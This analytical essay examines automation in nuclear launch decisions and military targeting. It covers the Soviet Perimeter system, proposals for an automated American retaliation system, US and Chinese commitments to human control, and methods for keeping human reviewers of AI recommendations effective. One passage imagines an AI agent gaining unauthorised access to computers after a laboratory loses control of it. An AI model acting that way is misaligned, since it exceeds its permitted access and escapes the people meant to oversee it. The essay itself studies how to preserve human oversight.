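The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, to ensure that its forces would retaliate even if an American strike killed the leadership. It went into service in the mid-1980s and is the only known system for semi-automatic nuclear retaliation.

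Accounts differ on how the Soviet Dead Hand system worked. In most of them, according to Horowitz, the system looked for signs of a nuclear attack and then tried to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it passed launch authority to lower-ranking officers and fired rockets that broadcast the launch order. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* describes a system that would have launched all the remaining missiles after sensing flashes and radioactivity. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on interviews with a Soviet officer who had worked on the system, reports that the leadership considered a fully automatic version but rejected it, leaving the final decision to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.

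A Russian commander said in 2011 that the system was on "combat duty", and a retired commander said in 2018 that it had been improved. Johnson mentions unconfirmed media reports that it now uses AI.

Perimeter could also have made a mistaken launch less likely. A leader who trusted it could wait out a doubtful warning, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. The system responded to nuclear explosions and lost communications, which together are much less likely to be a false alarm than signals on an early-warning screen.

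### The American proposal and the replies

Lowther and McGiffin proposed an American system in 2019, but a faster one. They argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons might soon leave too little time to detect an attack, decide on a response and order it. They listed three alternatives:

- forces that could absorb a surprise attack and still retaliate
- a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent
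- weapons placed close to the enemy, to put its leaders under the same time pressure and push them towards arms control

They found drawbacks in all three options and suggested a fourth, in which the president would choose responses in advance and AI would detect the attack, select the response and direct it. They said their main concern was shrinking decision time, whichever remedy the country chose. Lowther (2019) acknowledged in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* that the reaction was mostly critical.

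Their second article, War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, appeared five years later and is more specific. A new president would work through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up detection and remind the president of the earlier choice. The president could switch on automatic mode during a crisis and announce this to the enemy. The system would then match an attack to the nearest scenario and authorise the response itself. Several algorithms of different design would have to agree at each step, and a person would intervene if they did not.

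The manual mode addresses a real weakness. Lowther and McGiffin say that presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises, so a president would face a launch decision for the first time with only minutes to make it. Choices made calmly in advance could well be better, and making them doesn't require giving a machine launch authority.

The automatic mode is much harder to defend. The algorithms might share training data or a sensor feed, and would then make the same mistake. When they disagreed, a person would receive the hardest cases and the least time to decide them, which is the problem Bainbridge described in industrial plants. The system also could not respond to a stealthy attack that no sensor had detected, although the paper gives such attacks as a reason for building it.

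Automatic mode could not be left on for long, either. At the rate of 1979 and 1980, a ten-day crisis would produce about three alerts. If the system mistakenly confirmed 108 of every 100,000 alerts, as in the third row of the table, the chance of an accidental launch during the crisis would be about 0.3 percent. To be worth that risk, automatic mode would have to lower the chance of a deliberate attack in those ten days by more than 0.3 percentage points, even if an accidental war were no worse than a deliberate one. Nobody can estimate either number with confidence. But a large submarine fleet already deters such an attack, so automation can add little deterrence.

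Supporters of automated launch can argue that deterrence depends on certain retaliation. Retaliation would not bring back a destroyed country, so an enemy might hope that the surviving leaders would hold back, and a machine would remove that hope. Johnson sets out this argument and gives reasons to doubt it. People take revenge even when they gain nothing by it, so a human threat to retaliate is already believable. A machine whose decision could not be revoked would also let a cyberattack, false data or a third party's deception start a war that neither government wanted. He adds that giving the decision to a machine would breach the principle that only a proper authority may take a country to war.

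### Who might automate

Horowitz notes that there is almost no evidence yet on how AI affects nuclear stability, and that there are good arguments on both sides. He proposes that a government's choice about automation will depend mainly on its confidence in its *second-strike capability*, meaning forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. Governments have little reason to accept the risks of automation unless they fear losing their weapons or leaders in a first strike. He suggests North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as examples of governments with this fear, and notes Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons.

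Perimeter fits this argument, since the Soviet leaders who built it feared an attack on themselves. But Russia has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, so confidence must depend on more than the number of weapons. Horowitz also expects authoritarian leaders to be more tempted to automate, because they distrust their own officers and might prefer a machine that cannot disobey. With so few nuclear states, the two explanations will be hard to separate.

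AI could damage that confidence. Better analysis of drone and satellite images might help an enemy find mobile missile launchers, and networks of undersea sensors might help it track submarines. Horowitz doubts that this will work well enough soon. An attacker would have to find every launcher at once and hit them before they moved, and tracking submarines would take a vast number of sensors with better batteries than exist today. Still, fear alone of such tracking might lead a government to automate.

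Automation could also serve an aggressor. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, asked more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened a nuclear strike if NATO intervened. Some read that a computer would launch automatically if it detected an intervention, and others read that people controlled the launch. When the launch was automated, members of the public were 13 percentage points more likely to believe the threat, and members of parliament were nine points more likely to support backing down.

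The second result is weak. A nine-point gap could easily arise by chance if the politicians were divided into two groups of about 50. The politicians did not find the automated threat more believable on average, which makes it less clear why they would give way to it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less certain of their estimates and therefore more cautious. Respondents were also told that the system existed, whereas a real government would have to convince its enemy of that without revealing the software. The result for the public is stronger, but the public would not make the decision.

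Singer thinks no leader will hand over a launch decision to AI, because politicians trust their own judgement, voters would be appalled, and authoritarian rulers guard this power more closely than any other. He cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. He instead expects AI to make human decisions worse by feeding an arms race, spreading false information and shortening the time to respond. He points out that in the Cuban missile crisis, American leaders considered some of their most dangerous options in the first days and had time to discard them.

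His argument is persuasive for a first strike, where a leader has strong reasons to keep control. It is weaker for retaliation after the leader's death, because the Soviet leadership arranged for others to decide in that case. But AI can affect the decision even if a leader delegates nothing, because software may already have shaped the options.

Herbert Lin, a Stanford specialist in cyber policy, weighs benefits against drawbacks in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025). The balance differs from task to task. An error in a program that detects a rocket plume ten seconds sooner need not be disastrous if radar and a person must still confirm the detection, but the same error in a program that authorises a nuclear launch could start a war.

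### The rules in force

The United States stated its policy most clearly in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised to keep a person involved in every step "critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and analysis.

Congress followed with section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, which states as policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It names three things to protect: the functioning of the weapons, the checking of messages from commanders, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions". The Congressional Research Service was still citing it as current in January 2026. The word "should" makes the policy weaker than a ban. It would be hard to reconcile with the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin propose,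 but would allow AI in early warning.

The Trump administration has kept the main commitment. In February 2026 a senior defence official told the Washington Post that a human remained in the loop "on all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons", according to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control*. The official added that the administration was not considering any plan to hand the decision to AI. The statement is narrower than the 2022 promise because it does not mention the information behind the decision, but a short press statement may not have been meant to narrow the policy.

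President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and, according to the White House, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Singer describes this as an agreement that AI should never have the authority to launch, which is a fair reading of the aim but stronger than the text. The two leaders signed no treaty and set up no inspections, and in August 2026 Schwartz and Horowitz still called the understanding informal.

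Britain and France have made similar commitments, but Horowitz does not list Russia among the states that have. All of these commitments concern who makes the decision, so a president who decided in two minutes, based on one warning and a machine's recommendation, would still satisfy them.

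## Ways to keep human decisions reliable

Even if a government promises that its president will make the decision, the president still needs enough time and good evidence to make it well. Governments can provide some of both, limit how many cases each person has to judge, and make a machine's work easier to check. Militaries have published few trials of these measures, so much of the best evidence comes from hospitals and aviation.

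### Gaining time

Leaders can safely wait before deciding whether to retaliate if their forces can survive a first strike. In Blair's timeline, American submarines could retaliate after the first warheads had landed, provided an order still reached them. Better-protected communications and clear rules of succession would help ensure that it did, but more submarines would not. From 1961 to 1990 the US Air Force always had a command aircraft, code-named Looking Glass, in the air, with a general aboard who could send launch orders if the command posts on the ground were destroyed. Survivable forces and communications are expensive, and the next 12 American missile submarines alone will cost more than $120 billion. Nobody can test how much these measures would calm a leader during a real warning.

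Lowering alert levels deliberately slows a launch, which leaves time to discover a mistake. Crews need hours or days to carry out a launch order if they store warheads apart from missiles or lock a switch by hand in each silo. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers and 450 older missiles off alert without waiting for a treaty. Eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev announced that 503 Soviet missiles would come off alert. Many of these missiles were already due for retirement, so both leaders' concessions were smaller than they appeared.

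The main objection to lowering the alert level of missiles is that a government raising it again in a crisis would appear to be preparing an attack, and a rival might strike before it finished. Lowering alert levels is therefore safest for states with other forces that would survive such a strike. In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other, which avoided this danger but gained almost no time, because either side could quickly restore the targets.

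Organisations can also build short pauses into their procedures. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist makes a team stop before the first incision to confirm the patient, the operation and the expected problems. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent of patients after eight hospitals around the world adopted it. In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths after 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted it, most of them because the province required public reporting. Neither study assigned hospitals at random, but a likely explanation for the difference is that some Ontario teams ticked the boxes without stopping to talk, and a pause in a military procedure could fail in the same way.

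Stock exchanges use automatic halts, one of which stopped the fall in futures during the Flash Crash. A military could similarly program its weapons to stop returning fire after a set number of shots until an officer renews the order. Suppose two sides each answer an attack with 1.2 times as many shots. An exchange of fire that starts with 10 shots reaches about 380 after ten full rounds. If one side's weapons stop at 20 shots a round, the other side never fires more than 24, so a limit on one side alone can contain the fighting. The limited side receives slightly more fire than it returns, and the limit works only against an enemy that responds in proportion, not one that wants a war.

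Halts can backfire when people expect them. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day if a main index fell 7 percent. The index fell that far on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator then suspended the rule. Many observers thought traders had hurried to sell before the market closed. A commander who knew that the weapons were about to stop might likewise fire early.

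### Crisis channels

Leaders can use a crisis channel to ask a rival about a warning before acting on it. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. In June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that US aircraft were flying towards the area only to investigate.

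Crisis communication channels help only if officials answer. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, US diplomats in Beijing could not reach Chinese officials for hours. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents on 25 and 26 September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Neither statement defines an incident. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, expects that one trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He says both governments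 would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side.

If engineers in Beijing found an intruder in the power grid, a prompt warning that an American laboratory had lost control of an AI agent might keep leaders from treating the intrusion as an attack. But a real attacker could send the same message, so Beijing would want technical proof, and Washington might not want to reveal it. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

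Progress since September has been slow or hard to see. On 11 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the countries were still establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. On 17 November public statements still did not indicate who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

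Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen two days later. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview, he said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. The second commitment is much broader, because a president who personally starts a war satisfies the first even if machines then approve every strike. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had called for both countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

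### Limiting the load

The simplest protection against overload is a cap on the number of cases each reviewer handles. US federal rules limit each technician who checks cervical smears for signs of cancer to 100 slides a day, and forbid laboratories from treating that maximum as a target. The limit followed press reports in the 1980s that overworked technicians were missing tumours.

When laboratories bought machines that pick out the parts of a slide worth examining, regulators let them count a slide as half if the technician looked only at those parts. This in principle raised the cap from 100 slides a day to 200. In 2010 Tarik Elsheikh and colleagues reported that technicians using one such machine became significantly less accurate above 100 slides a day. The study followed only a few technicians, but it suggests that a military should set its cap by measured accuracy, not by how much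 work the software seems to save.

A cap also needs a rule for cases that exceed it. In a planned bombing campaign, strikes can wait, so the excess cases require either more reviewers or fewer strikes that day. A cap would do harm on a ship facing an incoming missile, because the crew cannot postpone its response.

Sorting cases reduces reviewers' load without turning any cases away. Suppose software produces 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and reviewers have 100 hours. They can spend six minutes on each case, or let software choose 200 cases and spend half an hour on each of those. Assume a six-minute review has a 40 percent chance of catching an error and a half-hour review has an 80 percent chance.

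| Method | Errors that reviewers see | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Review all 1,000 cases | 50 | 20 |
| Review 200, good sorting | 40 | 32 |
| Review 200, poor sorting | 20 | 16 |

With these invented numbers, sorting helps only if more than half of the errors are among the 200 cases. The Swedish cancer trial shows that good sorting is possible. But software that selected the cases with its lowest confidence scores could have missed the Minab school, because the old label looked certain. It would be safer to select cases by facts independent of the software's confidence, such as the age of the latest image, the distance to the nearest homes and the harm a mistake would do.

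Staff should also check a random sample of the cases the software left out. Checking 50 of the other 800 would take 25 hours and uncover, on average, 1.5 errors if the sorting was poor and 0.5 if it was good. Staff would need results from several lists to tell poor sorting from good.

### Approving rules in advance

People can also decide before a crisis by approving a rule for it. Aviation adopted one after two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002, killing 71 people. A controller had told one crew to descend while their collision-avoidance system was instructing them to climb. They obeyed the controller and descended, as did the other crew, who were following their own system. International rules now require pilots to follow the system if it conflicts with the controller. The rule works because it settles one narrow question and the two aircraft's systems coordinate their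 instructions.

Army Cyber Command is moving towards approval by rule. Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, reports that personnel watch AI agents do routine tasks, while a governance board decides whether an agent may continue a task unsupervised. For now, every team of agents checks in with people daily. The attraction is speed. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank said an agent could do in two days what took an analytics officer six months.

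Approving a rule is different from approving each action it leads to. Imagine that an officer authorises strikes on any vehicle that software identifies as a missile launcher, provided that no building stands within 100 metres. The officer can discuss the rule with lawyers and test it on old images, which is impossible in a two-minute review of a single strike. But the officer approves the strikes without seeing any of the vehicles. A strike will go ahead even if a family is sheltering beside the vehicle or a ceasefire began that morning, unless the rule accounts for such things. A flaw in the rule can also keep causing wrong strikes until someone suspends it, while misjudging a single case causes only one.

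Some judgements are hard to write down as rules. In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) explains that British targeting staffs ask a legal adviser whether they could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser whether they should. A lawful strike might still split a coalition or anger a community whose help the military needs, and no fixed rule settles whether to go ahead. Summers thinks the present kind of oversight cannot continue at machine speed, and urges allied governments to agree now on which judgements must stay human.

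Circumstances can also change after approval. Tan imagines a commander who sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, which scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the approval still covers a search for single tanks nearby, or who would be responsible for an unlawful strike on one. A commander can limit such problems by giving each rule an expiry time, an area and a maximum number of strikes, and by naming someone who may suspend it. Automatic air defences already work within preset limits like these.

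### Improving supervision

Training has some effect on how people use advice. West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, though their training may not be the reason. A two-minute exercise made officials less overconfident. In a 2008 experiment with a simulated spacecraft life-support system, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey let some people see a diagnostic aid fail during practice. They later checked its advice more thoroughly than people who had only been told that it could fail. But seeing it fail did not reliably stop people from following a wrong diagnosis.

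Staff also need to keep doing some of the work by hand. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks that are usually automated, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Targeting analysts could practise by building some cases from raw images each week, though this would take hours that commanders might prefer to spend on live targets.

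Displays can show reviewers how much to trust a recommendation. In a 2006 simulator study, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter gave instructor pilots an aid that diagnosed icing. Some pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while others could see its confidence change from moment to moment. Those who saw the changes stalled less often and were more likely to reverse a wrong response. A targeting display could similarly show the date of the newest image and the origin of each report, so that three reports copied from one database entry would not look like three separate confirmations. Adding this information would cost little, but it would reveal only problems that someone had recorded.

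Another method has people commit to an answer before they see the machine's, so that they can compare the two and look again if they disagree. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that this and other designs that force people to think reduced reliance on wrong advice in a task about choosing foods. People liked these designs least. When Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tried the method with 19 veterinary radiologists in 2022, those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, so they may have corrected more of its errors but also rejected more of its good advice. The method also takes longer, because reviewers must judge the raw evidence themselves, so it suits serious or uncertain cases better than a queue of hundreds.

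Planted errors are meant to help people catch rare faults, which they often miss. At many airports, software inserts images of guns and bombs into X-rays of real bags, then displays a message saying that it was a test. In 2007 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards. Reviewers soon learn that the errors were planted, so this method need not damage trust in the machine as much as making it fail on purpose, an approach Bainbridge rejected.

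Planted cases also measure reviewers' accuracy. If a reviewer catches 60 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between 50 and 70 percent. Planted correct cases would show how often the reviewer overturns good advice, and together the two rates indicate whether review helps. But a planted case might enter live operations, as test data did at NORAD in 1979, so software would have to keep planted targets from ever reaching a weapon.

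Finally, a military needs to test the person and the machine together, under the conditions in which the machine fails. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, the US National Transportation Safety Board examined in 2019 how Boeing had assessed the aircraft. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a mistaken automatic movement of the tail. Its simulator tests reproduced that movement but not the sensor failure behind it, which in the accidents also set off several other warnings. A targeting trial that inserted one wrong label into an otherwise calm day would repeat Boeing's mistake. A useful trial would also include a long queue, tired staff and old images, and would measure how many wrong targets the whole team approved.

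### What the rules require

Outside nuclear weapons, the main American rule on human judgement is Directive 3000.09. The current published version appears to be the one that took effect in January 2023. Its central requirement, in the US Department of Defense's summary, is that weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", which Human Rights Watch (2023) called a missed opportunity to clear up an ambiguity in the 2012 version. According to Tan, the United States had told the United Nations in 2016 that the wording was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the situation. That is a reasonable argument against one fixed standard for a ship's gun and a drone, but the flexible wording also leaves the Pentagon free to accept a 20-second review.

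In May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told senators that the directive "absolutely needs updating" and predicted that such policies would change more often (The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*). The White House's 90-day deadline for an update passed by the end of September, so the directive should already have changed or be about to. Tan wants the new version to cover AI agents that plan operations and recommend actions, because it is unclear where they fit in definitions written for weapons. That gap matters in a case like Minab, where AI was used on the target list, not in the missile.

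Witnesses told members of Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio reports. A reviewer can approve a recommendation just by signing it, but verifying it takes the time and access to compare it with evidence that does not come from the same machine or database. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university ethics centre, but none from the Pentagon or a company that builds the systems. The commission also cannot pass laws. The witnesses' warning nevertheless agrees with what investigators found at Minab. Congress could act on it by requiring logs of which evidence each reviewer opened and for how long.

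UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. On 21 November 2026 they gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). Most countries favoured a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one, and members changed "negotiate" to "develop" in the mandate (Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also names Israel as an opponent. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a significant achievement, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed negotiations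 a month earlier.

The details under discussion include the quality of supervision. A May 2025 draft quoted by Kahn and colleagues would have states take measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". A separate, non-binding declaration that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024 calls for training to counter this bias. Neither passage sets a standard for judging whether a military has done enough.

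### Whether a slower state loses

The strongest objection to these checks is that an enemy will not wait for them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries. If it succeeds, an American commander who stops to check may lose ships or launchers before deciding how to use them.

Many of the measures do not slow anyone down in battle. Before a war starts, militaries can build survivable forces, train reviewers, test teams and label their images with dates. Adding reviewers shortens the queue of cases awaiting review. The objection that safeguards slow a military down applies mainly to pauses, caps, lower alert levels and independent judgement of each case.

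Faster approval helps only if approval is what limits a force's strikes. US forces struck just over 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, about as many as Maven can reportedly recommend in an hour, and the daily average then fell. Aircraft, munitions and the supply of worthwhile targets probably limited the campaign more than approval did. When munitions are scarce, accuracy can matter more than speed. A force with 500 missiles hits 450 valid targets if 90 percent of its choices are right and 400 if 80 percent are, however quickly it approves them.

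The objection is much stronger for mobile launchers, cyberattacks and missile defence, where a target or an opportunity disappears within minutes. But acting faster can also mean acting on less information. Michael told senators that a planned space-based interceptor might hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch. In Blair's timeline, warning crews do not report their confidence in an attack until the fourth minute. Firing that early could save a city in a war already under way, but in peacetime the interceptor might destroy a test missile or a satellite launcher before anyone had time to identify it.

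Competition can discourage slower decisions even when they would make both sides safer, but rivals can observe some forms of restraint. In 1991, satellites could detect American bombers leaving their alert areas, and Gorbachev could respond with similar steps. Governments can therefore negotiate over alert levels and the placement of forces more easily than over human review, which a rival cannot observe. They can still adopt review measures without an agreement if those measures slow decisions only slightly.
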